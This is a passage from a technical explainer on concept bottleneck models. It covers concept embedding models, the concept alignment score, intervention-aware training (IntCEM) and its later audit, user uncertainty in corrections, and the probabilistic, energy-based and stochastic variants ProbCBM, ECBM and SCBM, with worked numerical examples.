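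The Dot result is one such case, since the label depends on whether the arrows are on the same side or on opposite sides, which is another XOR-like rule. A non-linear predictor given the true concept values could reach 75 per cent accuracy, about 27 points above the scalar CBMs. Only the remaining 22 points of the CEM's lead require information that the concepts leave out.

### The concept alignment score

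Concept accuracy evaluates only a concept's predicted probability, but the label predictor receives the whole vector. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore introduced the concept alignment score (CAS), which measures whether inputs with similar representations of a concept also have the same true value for it.

For each concept, a clustering algorithm called k-medoids groups the test inputs by the similarity of their representations. The next step measures how homogeneous the groups are:

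h = 1 − H(C|Π) / H(C).

Here H(C) is the entropy of the concept's true value, a measure of how uncertain it is, and H(C|Π) is the entropy that remains once the input's cluster is known. If every cluster contains only birds with white wings or only birds without them, h is 1. If the clusters give no information about white wings, h is 0. The CAS is the average of h over all concepts and over numbers of clusters from two to the number of test inputs, in steps of 50.

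Suppose 100 photographs, half of them showing white wings, are split into two clusters of 50. If one cluster has 45 birds with white wings and the other has 5, then H(C) is 1 bit, H(C|Π) is about 0.47 bits and h is about 0.53. Guessing the majority value in each cluster would be right 90 per cent of the time, so h is a stricter measure than accuracy.

The table shows the scores multiplied by 100.

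| | No concepts | Scalar, rounded | Scalar, probabilities | Hybrid | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 79.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Trigonometric | 63.0 | 85.8 | 97.8 | 73.8 | 97.6 |
| Dot | 57.3 | 93.4 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 96.0 |
| CUB | 82.1 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| CelebA | 71.7 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 79.5 |

The CEM scored about as well as, or better than, the best scalar CBM on every task. It beat the hybrid by more than 20 points on Trigonometric and Dot. Part of that gap arises because, when applying the measure, the researchers represented each concept in the hybrid by its own unit together with all the unlabelled units. On CUB, this gives each concept 1,681 numbers, 1,680 of which are the same for every concept.

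A high CAS does not rule out leakage. The score falls when inputs with different concept values are clustered together, but a vector can separate those values cleanly and still hold much other information. On CUB, for example, the network without concept labels scored higher than both scalar CBMs. The researchers suggest that this is because many CUB concepts belong to particular species. A network that groups birds by species will also group them by wing colour, even without wing colour labels. The score also rises automatically as clusters get smaller, since a cluster of one bird is always homogeneous.

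### The information plane

To explain why scalar CBMs lose accuracy, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used the information plane, a method from *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017). It plots how much information a layer holds about the input against how much it holds about the label, with one point for each stage of training. In the CEM and the hybrid, information about the input rose throughout training. In the scalar CBMs and the network without concepts, some of it disappeared. The researchers concluded that narrow bottlenecks compress the input too much, while embeddings let useful information through.

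The paper's accuracy results weaken this explanation. The network without concepts also lost information about the input, yet it reached 99.3 per cent accuracy on XOR and 97.6 per cent on Dot, so a network can discard much of its input and still keep what it needs to predict the label.

The mutual information estimates are also doubtful. For an ordinary network with continuous inputs, the true mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite, as *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) points out, so any finite estimate depends on the method. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added random noise to the bottleneck, with variance proportional to its width. On Dot, the variance was 2.56 for the CEM and 0.02 for the scalar CBMs, which makes their curves hard to compare.

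*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) had already found that the shape of these curves depends mainly on the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its total input. Functions that flatten out at both ends produce the late loss of information. A scalar CBM uses one of these, the sigmoid, while a CEM uses the leaky ReLU, which does not flatten out. The activation function could therefore account for much of the difference between the two, though not for the loss in the network without concepts, which mostly used leaky ReLUs. Saxe and colleagues also showed that total information about the input can keep rising while a network discards the irrelevant part. However, *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used other estimation methods and reported compression even without flattening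 functions. The information plane is thus weak evidence for why CEMs are more accurate.

### Predicting concepts that were not in the training labels

Another experiment tested whether the embeddings also contain information about concepts the model wasn't trained on. The researchers trained a CEM and a hybrid on 28 of CUB's 112 concepts. They froze both models and trained a linear classifier for each of the other 84 concepts, with the whole bottleneck as its input. The classifiers were right 94.33 per cent of the time with the CEM's bottleneck and 91.83 per cent with the hybrid's. Both figures are high partly because most of the concepts are absent from most birds.

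Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took this as a sign that the CEM learns richer and more interpretable concepts. Their plots of the embeddings support the idea. The vectors for "has white wings" form two clear clusters, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without, and birds of the same species lie close together within each cluster. This could help a user look up similar birds, for example.

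The same result can also count as leakage. The vector for "has white wings" is supposed to represent wing colour, but it seems to contain information about the species. In CUB, every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so a bottleneck that identifies the species also determines the other 84 concepts. The experiment cannot separate information about the species from information about those concepts, or show how much of either goes beyond what the true values of the 28 concepts already provide. Some of the 84 can be predicted from those values, since birds with one feature often have another. The researchers did not include a baseline classifier trained on the 28 true values.

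### Correct and incorrect interventions

The researchers then replaced the model's predictions for randomly chosen concepts with the dataset's own labels. On CUB, they corrected whole groups of concepts at a time. They describe accuracy after these corrections as a measure of user trust, although no users took part. They published the results as intervention curves, without exact values.

The CEM's accuracy rose clearly with more corrections. The hybrid's accuracy barely changed, and after several corrections it fell below even that of the scalar CBMs. On CelebA, the CEM also did much better than scalar CBMs trained independently or sequentially, which improved only slightly. One would expect this with two attributes missing, because corrections leave the extra information in the CEM's embeddings in place. On CUB, where the concepts are complete, scalar CBMs with probabilities tended to gain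 more from corrections than the CEM did, unless they were trained sequentially.

A CEM trained without RandInt responded much less to corrections, so the two embeddings alone do not account for the result. The researchers also trained the other models with RandInt. It helped the scalar CBMs slightly on CUB but harmed them on CelebA, as the researchers had predicted for an incomplete concept set. The hybrid remained well behind the CEM.

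Real experts make mistakes, so the researchers also set concepts to the wrong value on purpose. The scalar CBMs lost accuracy quickly. The CEM's accuracy fell only after a few errors, and the hybrid's hardly changed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the CEM is more robust because even the wrong embedding contains useful information about the label. If a user wrongly denies that a bird has webbed feet, the inactive embedding still comes from the same photograph and can help the model identify the right species.

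This robustness makes interventions harder to interpret when they are used to answer "what if" questions. A user might set "webbed feet" to false to find out how much the prediction depends on them. If the label stays the same, the feet may be unimportant, or the inactive embedding may still have carried enough information to identify the species.

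## Training the model to make use of interventions

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that RandInt's random corrections do not reward a CEM for predicting more accurately as more concepts are corrected, and do not prepare it for a user who corrects the most useful concepts first.

The intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM) has the same embeddings, probabilities and label predictor as a CEM, plus a small network, the policy ψ, that selects the next concept to correct. During training, ψ selects several concepts in a row to correct, and the loss penalizes a wrong label more heavily after these corrections than before them. Once the model is in use, ψ can suggest which concept a person should check.

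### One training step

The policy takes as input the current bottleneck and the mask μ, which has a 1 for each concept already corrected and a 0 for each of the others. It outputs the probability of correcting each concept next. On CUB, it chooses among the 28 groups of concepts instead of the 112 individual concepts.

For each training image, the procedure is:

1. Draw an initial mask μ⁽⁰⁾ that includes each group with probability 0.25, and set the concepts in it to their true values.
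2. Draw the horizon T, the number of further corrections, from the whole numbers between 1 and a maximum.
3. Run ψ, draw one concept or group from its probabilities, set it to its true value and recompute the bottleneck. Repeat this T times. The resulting sequence of corrections is the trajectory.
4. Predict the label twice, once before the T corrections and once after them.
5. Compute the penalties and adjust the whole network, including ψ.

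The maximum horizon starts at 2 and grows by 0.5 per cent per training step until it reaches 6, which takes about 220 steps, or 12 passes through the bird data. The researchers kept early trajectories short so that the model could first learn the concepts. At the full horizon, an average bird image gets about 7 corrected groups from the initial mask and up to 3.5 more from the policy.

### The three penalties

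The training objective is

L = λ_roll · L_roll + L_pred + λ_concept · L_concept.

The concept penalty L_concept is the same cross-entropy as in a CEM. The label penalty combines the two predictions:

L_pred = [CE(y, ŷ⁽⁰⁾) + γ^T · CE(y, ŷ⁽ᵀ⁾)] / (1 + γ^T).

CE is the cross-entropy, ŷ⁽⁰⁾ is the prediction before the trajectory and ŷ⁽ᵀ⁾ is the prediction after it. The researchers set γ to 1.1. After six corrections the factor is 1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77, so the loss penalises a mistake at the end 77 per cent more than the same mistake at the start. Dividing by 1 + γ^T gives the final prediction a weight of 64 per cent and the initial prediction 36 per cent. After a single correction, the weights are 52 and 48 per cent.

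This extra penalty was meant to answer the main objection to RandInt, but it may not matter much. On CUB, the model responded to corrections about equally well for every γ tested between 0.5 and 2, even though γ = 0.5 reverses the intended incentive by penalizing a mistake after six corrections only 1/64 as much as one made before any.

The third term, L_roll, trains the policy to imitate an oracle called Skyline. At each step, Skyline tries the true value of every remaining concept and selects the one that gives the correct label the highest probability. It is greedy, meaning it looks only one correction ahead. It also needs the correct label, so it can be used only during training. The penalty is −log ψ(c\*), averaged over the trajectory, where c\* is Skyline's choice. Suppose correcting the raven's size would raise the probability of "raven" from 0.3 to 0.8, more than any other correction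 would. The penalty for that step is 1.61 if ψ gives "size" a probability of 0.2, and 0.22 if ψ gives it 0.8.

The weight λ_roll reflects how much a developer values fast improvement from a few corrections. The researchers tried 0.1, 1 and 5, and chose the value with the largest area under the intervention curve on validation data, which was 1 for the birds and 5 for the faces.

### How the policy learns from the label

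The policy also learns directly from the label penalty, because the formula for a correction is differentiable in the mask. With q = μc + (1 − μ)p and ĉ = qc⁺ + (1 − q)c⁻, for a single concept, the derivative is

∂ĉ/∂μ = (c − p)(c⁺ − c⁻).

With a linear label predictor, multiplying this by the weights w gives (c − p) · w·(c⁺ − c⁻), which is exactly how much the correction changes a label's score. For the half-hidden lizard, the correction raises the score for "reptile" by 2.7. The gradient therefore pushes ψ towards corrections that lower the label penalty and away from those that raise it.

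Drawing a concept from ψ's probabilities provides no useful gradient, because the choice is all-or-nothing and a tiny change in the probabilities usually doesn't alter it. IntCEM solves this with the Gumbel-Softmax method, which adds random noise to the log-probabilities and then applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The noise for each concept is −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.

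Suppose ψ gives three concepts the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5.

| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Noise | −0.48 | 1.50 | 0.37 |
| Sum | −0.99 | 0.30 | −1.94 |
| Softmax of the sums | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Choice | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model corrects concept 2, which has the largest sum. Over many draws, this selects each concept in proportion to its probability. Training computes the gradient using the smooth values 0.20, 0.72 and 0.08 instead of the discrete choice, so the label penalty can adjust ψ.

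Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also applied this training to scalar CBMs on the reduced CUB task, with much weaker results. Models with logits became more accurate after many corrections but varied widely between runs. Models with probabilities did not improve, and some got worse. The researchers suggest that the weaker results are partly because, as with RandInt, each correction in a scalar CBM blocks the gradient to the encoder.

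### Accuracy after corrections

The researchers compared IntCEM with a CEM of the same architecture, training each model five times. The table gives label accuracy in per cent after corrections from the dataset's own labels.

| Concepts corrected | CEM, random order | CEM, Skyline | IntCEM, random order | IntCEM, ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 25% | 84.1 | 95.3 | 88.5 | 94.1 |
| CUB, 50% | 89.7 | 96.9 | 96.1 | 99.2 |
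| CUB, 75% | 94.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| CUB, 100% | 96.8 | 96.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| CelebA, 25% | 33.3 | 44.3 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| CelebA, 50% | 38.8 | 48.6 | 52.0 | 62.0 |
| CelebA, 75% | 41.6 | 48.6 | 57.0 | 66.5 |
| CelebA, 100% | 48.1 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

The paper describes a gain of about 10 points on both datasets from randomly correcting a quarter of the concepts. This is right for CUB, where IntCEM rose from 78.0 to 88.5 per cent, while the CEM gained about 5 points from a slightly higher start. On CelebA, random corrections added only about 4 points to IntCEM's initial 38.1 per cent, and the gain reached nearly 10 points only with the learned policy. IntCEM was also 7 points ahead of the CEM on CelebA before any correction, so most of its 9-point lead with a quarter of the concepts corrected did not come from the corrections.

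With enough corrections, IntCEM corrected in random order outperforms a CEM whose corrections are chosen by an oracle, called Skyline. IntCEM moves ahead at some point between 50 and 75 per cent of concepts corrected on CUB, and between 25 and 50 per cent on CelebA. In two further tasks, where the models judged whether the sum of twelve handwritten digits was at least half the largest possible sum, IntCEM moved ahead only once every concept was corrected. The paper overstates Skyline's performance as the best a CEM can theoretically reach, because Skyline chooses corrections greedily and may not find the best set.

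The Skyline results also show that some correct answers harm a CEM. In the digit task with all concepts labelled, the CEM's AUC under Skyline was 99.5 per cent with three quarters of the concepts corrected, but 96.7 per cent with all of them corrected. The oracle could postpone the harmful corrections, but it had to make them by the time every concept was corrected.

#### The learned policy against simpler rules

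Cooperative Prediction (CooP) is an existing rule for choosing the next concept to correct. It uses an adjustable weighted sum of the model's uncertainty about a concept and how much correcting that concept is expected to change the probability of the predicted label. With a quarter of the concepts corrected, ψ beat CooP by about 1.6 points on both digit tasks and trailed it by 0.6 points on both versions of CUB. On CelebA it trailed by 3 points, so the paper's summary that ψ is as good as CooP or better does not hold there. Even a rule that picks the most uncertain concept did better than ψ on CelebA, with 50.8 per cent against 47.6.

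The policy's advantage is speed. On CUB it took 2.9 milliseconds, no longer than a random choice, while CooP took 4.8. CooP also needs a search for its two weights, which took up to 45 minutes. On CelebA, which has only six concepts, the policy and CooP were equally fast.

To test whether ψ matters during training, the researchers trained a version of IntCEM on trajectories of random concepts instead of ones chosen by ψ, then gave both versions random corrections. With a quarter of the concepts corrected, accuracy on CUB was 88.5 per cent whether or not ψ was used in training. The other tasks also showed almost no difference, except CelebA, where accuracy was 42.3 per cent with ψ and 33.5 without it. On CUB, IntCEM's better response to random corrections therefore seems to come from training with more of them, and a learned choice of concepts adds little. ψ is still useful on CUB for choosing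 what to correct, since correcting the concepts it selected instead of random ones raised accuracy from 88.5 to 94.1 per cent. A policy trained by imitation after the rest of the network did no better on CUB than random choice.

### Costs and wrong corrections

An IntCEM took 65 seconds per pass through the CUB training data, compared with 41 for a CEM, and needed 224 passes on average instead of 174. Training therefore took about four hours instead of two, although the number of passes varied considerably between runs. Each pass took longer partly because Skyline has to try every remaining group at each step of a trajectory.

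Developers must also tune λ_roll and λ_concept. A high λ_roll makes the concept predictions worse, perhaps because the model can depend on human corrections. Explanations then become less reliable for users who do not check them. On CUB, the average concept AUC fell from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent as λ_roll rose from 0.1 to 5.

Wrong corrections are a more serious problem. A few false answers had little effect on the CEM's accuracy, but only a handful sharply reduced IntCEM's, and the drop was larger when ψ chose the concepts. Every correction in training is true, so the model learns to rely on the values it receives. ψ also selects the concepts with the most influence on the label, so those are the ones that receive false answers. The researchers name this as a possible societal concern and suggest adding some form of error correction.

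### Less harm or more help

Other training methods aim to stop true corrections from making predictions worse. Verghese and colleagues randomly sample single steps in which one more concept is corrected, and penalise any increase in the label loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the step − loss before it).

Unlike IntCEM, this method needs no policy network, and the penalty cannot change the concept predictions. The researchers tested it on hybrid CBMs with 50 bird concepts and sampled 512 random orders for correcting them. They counted an order as harmful if the average loss at any point along it was higher than with no corrections. Training the model to do well when all the concepts are corrected still left 91.2 per cent of orders harmful. Adding the new penalty reduced this to 51.4 per cent and barely changed accuracy.

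A fall in harm does not have to mean that corrections help more. A model that ignores its user causes no harm at all, and one that starts from worse predictions has less to lose. Lai and colleagues, in their audit of November 2026, separated these explanations by splitting the effect of corrections into two averages:

loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − gain.

Harm is the average increase in loss, counting a correction as zero if it lowers the loss. Gain is the average decrease, counting a correction as zero if it raises the loss. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, in nats.

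The researchers repeated the experiment of Verghese and colleagues with 80 sets of concepts. In every set, the penalty again reduced harm along the correction orders, but the penalised model had a higher loss before, during and after corrections. The difference was about 0.005 nats after the models' confidence had been calibrated. In a second experiment, they fixed the starting predictions and trained only the responses to corrections. A first correction caused 8.5 per cent as much harm and 9.3 per cent as much gain in the penalised model as in the unpenalised one, so the penalised model had mainly learned to respond less. When the researchers rescaled both models' responses to cause equal harm on the data used for fitting, the models' average harm, gain and loss on the test data differed by less than 0.0005 nats.

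Their other main experiment used CEMs trained on breast ultrasound scans. One version minimised the average label loss over the possible partial corrections of each image, and the other minimised the highest. In all 21 combinations of training and test data, with both starting from the same predictions, the worst-case version reduced harm but reduced gain by even more. On the BUS-BRA collection, harm fell by 0.039 nats and gain by 0.073. The net loss came from cases in which the model predicted many concepts wrongly. When it predicted most of them correctly, the two versions did not clearly differ.

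#### IntCEM in the audit

Lai and colleagues then compared IntCEM with a matched CEM. For ultrasound, they used 732 BUS-BRA cases, labelled benign or malignant, with 24 concepts in six fields such as shape and margin. Two ultrasound specialists had labelled the concepts, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers trained 24 models of each kind and tested every way of correcting some but not all of the six fields. For CUB, they trained 30 models of each kind on fixed image features with sets of 50 concepts, and tested corrections of one concept at a time.

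The main comparison started both models from the CEM's predictions, then added each model's own response to the corrections. It scaled each model's responses by a single factor, chosen so that both models caused the same harm on the fitting data. This removes any advantage that comes only from responding more strongly. The table shows IntCEM's loss after correction minus the CEM's, in thousandths of a nat, so a positive number means the CEM had the lower loss.

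| | Breast ultrasound | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the CEM's start (main comparison) | +42.7 | +0.018 |
| Both from IntCEM's start | −49.2 | −0.039 |
| Each from its own start | −314.2 | +15.2 |
| Difference already present before correction | −299.7 | +15.3 |

On ultrasound, the CEM did better than IntCEM in the main comparison in all six repetitions, with a 95 per cent interval from 20.8 to 68.0, because IntCEM gained less from corrections. On CUB, the CEM did better in 28 of 30 pairs, but the difference was far below 0.5 thousandths, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a negligible difference. The main comparison therefore gives no evidence that intervention-aware training widens the range of useful corrections from a fixed start.

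It also does not show that the CEM uses corrections better. The result reverses when both models start from IntCEM's predictions, so each model's responses work best with the predictions they were trained alongside. The main comparison gives the CEM that advantage. When each model started from its own predictions, IntCEM was much better on ultrasound and slightly worse on CUB, and in both cases nearly all of the difference was there before any corrections.

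The ultrasound models were also poor. A model that always gave "malignant" a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats. The uncorrected IntCEM had a loss of 0.68 and the CEM 0.98, so much of IntCEM's advantage came from avoiding confident mistakes.

These results do not overturn the earlier ones on birds. In the 2023 tests on CUB, IntCEM started about 1 point below the CEM but gained twice as much accuracy when a quarter of the concepts were corrected, so a better start cannot explain the gain. The audit measured loss instead of accuracy and used fixed image features. Its matched test on birds corrected only one concept at a time, whereas IntCEM's largest gains came after many corrections. The CelebA result is more open to the audit's objection because IntCEM had a large lead from the start.

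### When people are unsure

All of these experiments take the true answers from a file instead of asking a user. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studied users who are unsure and give a probability instead of a yes or no. A CEM can use that probability directly as p, so if a user is 70 per cent sure that an animal has four legs, p is set to 0.7.

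For the half-hidden lizard, this raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.7 and the reptile score by (0.7 − 0.1) × 3 = 1.8, compared with 2.7 for a certain answer. But if the model had already predicted 0.9, the same answer would lower the score by 0.6, so a user who honestly reports their uncertainty can worsen a good prediction if they are less confident than the model.

#### Simulated uncertainty

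In one task, the models counted the ones in ten images of handwritten zeros and ones. The researchers blended each digit with an image of the opposite digit and changed its concept value to match. A setting δ controlled the amount of blending. The value for a zero was a random number between 0 and δ, and the value for a one was between 1 − δ and 1. Scalar CBMs and CEMs trained on certain values benefited much less from corrections even at low δ, and the CEM's decline was especially steep at 0.6. At that setting, about one in six values is on the wrong side of one half, so some values are misleading as well as vague.

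Training on uncertain concept values made CEMs more robust, but too much uncertainty was harmful. When Collins and colleagues withheld half the concepts, uncertain answers hurt both the CEM and the scalar CBM. Corrections lowered the scalar CBM's accuracy, and they judged the CEM relatively safer in that setting.

#### Answers from real people

The original CUB labels record whether each annotator was guessing, probably sure or definitely sure. The researchers had to convert these ratings to numbers for the model, and accuracy after corrections changed considerably with the number they assigned to "probably". An annotator may also be unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed but certain that it isn't rounded, and corrections were much less useful when the researchers spread the doubt over every beak shape.

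Collins and colleagues collected finer answers by asking 89 people to describe two birds each, giving a probability for every plausible option in all 28 concept groups. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, has 4,984 such answers. About half of the images were ones that both CEMs and scalar CBMs had got wrong. People tended to give probabilities that were too low for unlikely options and too high for likely ones, and they often chose 0, 100 or the interface's default of 50.

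CEMs handled these answers badly. Some corrections changed a wrong label to a right one, but others changed a right label to a wrong one, even when Skyline chose the concepts already knowing both the answers and the correct species. Models trained on uncertain labels did better but still had trouble. The dataset may be part of the problem, because CUB's standard concept values describe the species, so a person who honestly reports that the tail is hidden gives a different value from the one the model was trained on.

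Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues leave for future work how IntCEM should handle users who are unsure of their answers. IntCEM's performance drops sharply after false corrections, which suggests that it could be more vulnerable to mistaken answers than a CEM.

People also leave some mistakes uncorrected, and they sometimes change concepts for other reasons. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) found that the odds of a participant changing any concept were about five times higher when the model had got the concepts wrong. Even so, its fitted figures imply that a typical participant intervened in only about 12 per cent of those trials. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), only about half of the experts' interventions corrected errors. The rest adjusted features, and interventions became rarer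 over time, perhaps because participants had learned how the model behaved or because the novelty had worn off. IntCEM's training, by contrast, simulates a user who answers every question correctly.

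## Modelling uncertain concepts and links between concepts

A photograph taken from behind a bird does not show its belly, but a CEM still has to give "white belly" a probability. If that probability is 0.5, a user cannot tell whether the belly is hidden or visible but hard to judge. The CEM also estimates each concept separately, so confirming that a bird has a black crown does not change the estimate for a black throat. ProbCBM, a related probabilistic model, adds a measure of uncertainty for each concept. Other designs link the concepts, so that correcting one updates the rest.

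### A distribution for each concept

Kim, Jung and colleagues designed ProbCBM for images that leave a concept ambiguous (*Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2023). Some of the ambiguity comes from the training data, because CUB's concept labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph. Random cropping, which is common in training, can also cut the tail out of a picture whose label still lists it.

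For each concept, a CEM computes two vectors from the image. ProbCBM computes one normal (Gaussian) distribution over vectors of 16 numbers, with a mean μ and a separate variance v for each number:

z ~ N(μ(x), diag(v(x))).

Each point z drawn from this distribution is a possible embedding of the concept in this image. The distribution should be wider when the view of the concept is obstructed than when it is clear.

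Two more vectors, the anchors z⁺ and z⁻, stand for the concept being present and absent. Training sets them, but they are the same for every image, which makes them global embeddings. The probability of the concept depends on which anchor is closer:

p(c = 1 | z) = σ(a(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖)).

The double bars denote straight-line distance, and a is a positive scale that starts at 5 and changes during training. The model averages this probability over 50 draws of z.

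Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with z⁻ = (0, 0), z⁺ = (1.4, 0) and a = 5. A draw at (0.9, 1.2) is 1.5 away from z⁻ and 1.3 away from z⁺, so its probability is σ(5 × 0.2) = σ(1) = 0.73. At (0.5, 1.2) the two distances swap and the probability is 0.27. If half the draws for an image fall at each of these points, the average is 0.5. For another image, every draw might fall at (0.7, 1.2), which is equally far from both anchors and also gives 0.5. The two images get the same probability, but the first has a wider distribution.

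ProbCBM uses this width as the concept's uncertainty. Kim and colleagues calculate it as the geometric mean of the variances. This is based on the distribution's volume, which they measure with the determinant of the covariance matrix, here the product of the variances. For example, variances of 0.04 and 0.25 give √(0.04 × 0.25) = 0.1. The measure counts spread in every direction, including directions that barely affect which anchor is closer, so a large volume does not always mean that the probability is uncertain.

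The second anchor gives absent concepts their own target. A single anchor for "present" would be enough to define a probability, but the model would then learn to place absent concepts far from it, with much larger variances than present ones, and the volume would partly reflect whether a concept is absent.

### Training in two stages

ProbCBM learns the concepts first. Its concept penalty is the usual cross-entropy plus a small multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from a standard normal one, with mean 0 and variance 1. For one dimension it equals

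½(v + μ² − 1 − ln v).

With μ = 0, this term is 0 when v = 1 and about 1.8 when v = 0.01, and it grows without limit as v approaches 0. It keeps the variances from collapsing to zero, which would leave no uncertainty to report. Its weight is only 0.00005.

The second stage trains the label predictor, which concatenates the draws for all the concepts and uses a linear layer to turn them into one class embedding h (128-dimensional for the bird and animal data). Each label k has an anchor g_k, and the model applies a softmax to −d‖h − g_k‖, where d is another learned scale. The label with the nearest anchor gets the highest probability.

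During this stage, training replaces each concept draw with the correct anchor half the time. This resembles RandInt, but RandInt lets the label's gradient adjust the embedding that the true value selects. In ProbCBM, the concept stage is already over, so the label does not affect the anchors or the distributions.

That separation probably lowers accuracy. On CUB, ProbCBM classified 71.8 per cent of birds correctly, compared with 75.9 for a CEM and 70.8 for a scalar CBM, while all three predicted about 95.5 per cent of concepts correctly. Kim and colleagues attribute the CEM's lead to its joint training, which lets its embeddings carry other information about the label. The reason to use distributions is to estimate uncertainty, as they made almost no difference to accuracy. When the researchers replaced them with fixed vectors, accuracy fell by 0.3 points on smaller versions of the bird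 images and stayed the same on animals.

### Does the uncertainty follow what the image shows?

The first test used images of up to four handwritten digits. The concepts were the ten digits, and the label depended on which digits appeared. The digits came in pairs, such as 0 and 1, that never appeared together. ProbCBM predicted 99.8 per cent of the concepts and 99.8 per cent of the labels correctly. In the published examples, its uncertainty about whether an image had a 1 was low when the image had a 0 and much higher when the image had neither digit. Covering the top half of a 5 or a 7 raised the uncertainty for that digit and for the label.

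The researchers put a grey square, 64 pixels wide, in the middle of each bird photograph and counted how often uncertainty rose. Uncertainty rose for a larger share of images in ProbCBM than in a scalar CBM, a CEM, or a scalar CBM that estimated uncertainty by running many times with random units switched off. The comparison is loose, because the researchers measured uncertainty as volume in ProbCBM and as the entropy of the predicted probabilities in the other models. They also counted every increase as a success, whether or not the square hid the concept whose uncertainty rose.

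In a more informative check, Kim and colleagues sorted the bird predictions into ten groups by uncertainty. The more uncertain groups had lower accuracy for both concepts and labels. Larger patches and stronger colour changes raised the uncertainty further.

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025), which proposes a competing training method, reports that in a random sample of test images, ProbCBM often had low uncertainty even for concepts that were hard to see. The paper describes these examples as limited in scope.

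### Corrections that insert an anchor

When a user corrects a concept in ProbCBM, the model replaces its draws with z⁺ or z⁻, and the concept's uncertainty drops to zero. On CUB, accuracy rose steadily with the number of corrected groups and reached 100 per cent. It rose faster when the researchers corrected the most uncertain groups first than when they chose groups at random. They did not test whether choosing by volume works better than choosing the concepts whose probabilities are closest to one half.

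An anchor holds no information about the image. In the reptile example, confirming "four legs" in a CEM selects (2, 0) for the lizard and (1, 2) for the frog, which helps to separate them. In ProbCBM, the same answer inserts the same z⁺ for both animals. Once a user has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives only anchors, so its output depends only on the true concept values. ProbCBM can reach 100 per cent on CUB because those values identify the species. With an incomplete concept set, it would have the same accuracy limit as a fully corrected scalar CBM.

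Correcting a concept in a CEM inserts an embedding computed from the image, while ProbCBM inserts an anchor that is the same for every image. Noise in a photograph can therefore distort both of a CEM's embeddings for a concept, but it cannot change an anchor. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) overlooked this difference. It expected ProbCBM to respond to corrections about as well as a CEM because neither model links its concepts.

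### Why a correction stays with one concept

A CEM computes each concept's probability from that concept's own two embeddings, so correcting one concept cannot change the probability of another. The CEM thus treats the concepts as independent once the image x is known: P(cⱼ | x, cᵢ) = P(cⱼ | x).

A concept embedding model (CEM) can learn that black crowns and black throats go together, and it can raise both probabilities when it detects a dark head. But because it outputs a separate probability for each concept, it cannot show how the two are linked when it is unsure about both. Suppose the bird's head is in shadow and each concept gets a probability of 0.5. Among such pictures, the crown and throat might always match, or they might vary independently. The CEM outputs the same two probabilities in either case, although if the two always match, finding out whether the crown is black also reveals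 whether the throat is. Using that information fully requires a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of concept values.

### Energy-based models

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, represent the joint distribution with an energy, a number that is low when an image, a set of concept values and a label fit together well. Their model, the ECBM, adds up three energies, each from its own network:

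E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c · E_concept(x, c) + λ_g · E_global(c, y).

The first measures how well the label fits the image, the second how well the concepts fit the image, and the third how well the concepts fit one another and the label. As in a CEM, each concept has a positive and a negative embedding, but here the embeddings are the same for every image.

The probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−E), where E is its energy. Suppose a user confirms a yellow breast, and for a given label the energy is 1 with a yellow belly and 3 without. The probability of a yellow belly is then e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³) ≈ 0.88. With 112 concepts there are too many combinations to list, so the model searches for a low-energy one by gradient descent, holding any corrected values fixed, and rounds the result.

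On CUB, the ECBM predicted all 112 concepts correctly for 71.3 per cent of birds, compared with 39.6 per cent for the CEM, although their accuracy on individual concepts differed by less than a percentage point. This gain is less impressive than it looks because CUB's labels follow the species, so a model could get all 112 right by recognizing the species and giving the bird that species' labels. The CEM identified the species correctly for 79.6 per cent of birds, so doing this with its own species predictions would have doubled its score. On CelebA, where the labels belong to individual photographs, the ECBM led by only about 2 points on this measure.

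After corrections, the ECBM predicted the remaining concepts better than the other models, but it named fewer species correctly than a scalar CBM or a CEM trained with RandInt. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower species accuracy to the stricter bottlenecks of the other two models, which let a few correct concepts change the label substantially. The ECBM's first energy connects the image directly to the label, so a correction has less effect because the label also depends on evidence that bypasses the concepts.

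### A joint distribution over logits

The stochastic CBM (SCBM) of Vandenhirtz and colleagues replaces the separate concept logits of a scalar CBM with one joint Gaussian distribution:

η ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)).

The covariance matrix Σ shows which logits tend to rise and fall together. The model draws a set of logits, converts them to probabilities, draws a yes or no for each concept and passes only these yes-or-no values to the label predictor. One version computes Σ for each image, and another learns a single Σ for the whole dataset, which people can inspect as a map of related concepts.

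After a user corrects a set of concepts S, the model gives them new logits η′ and moves the means of the remaining concepts R to

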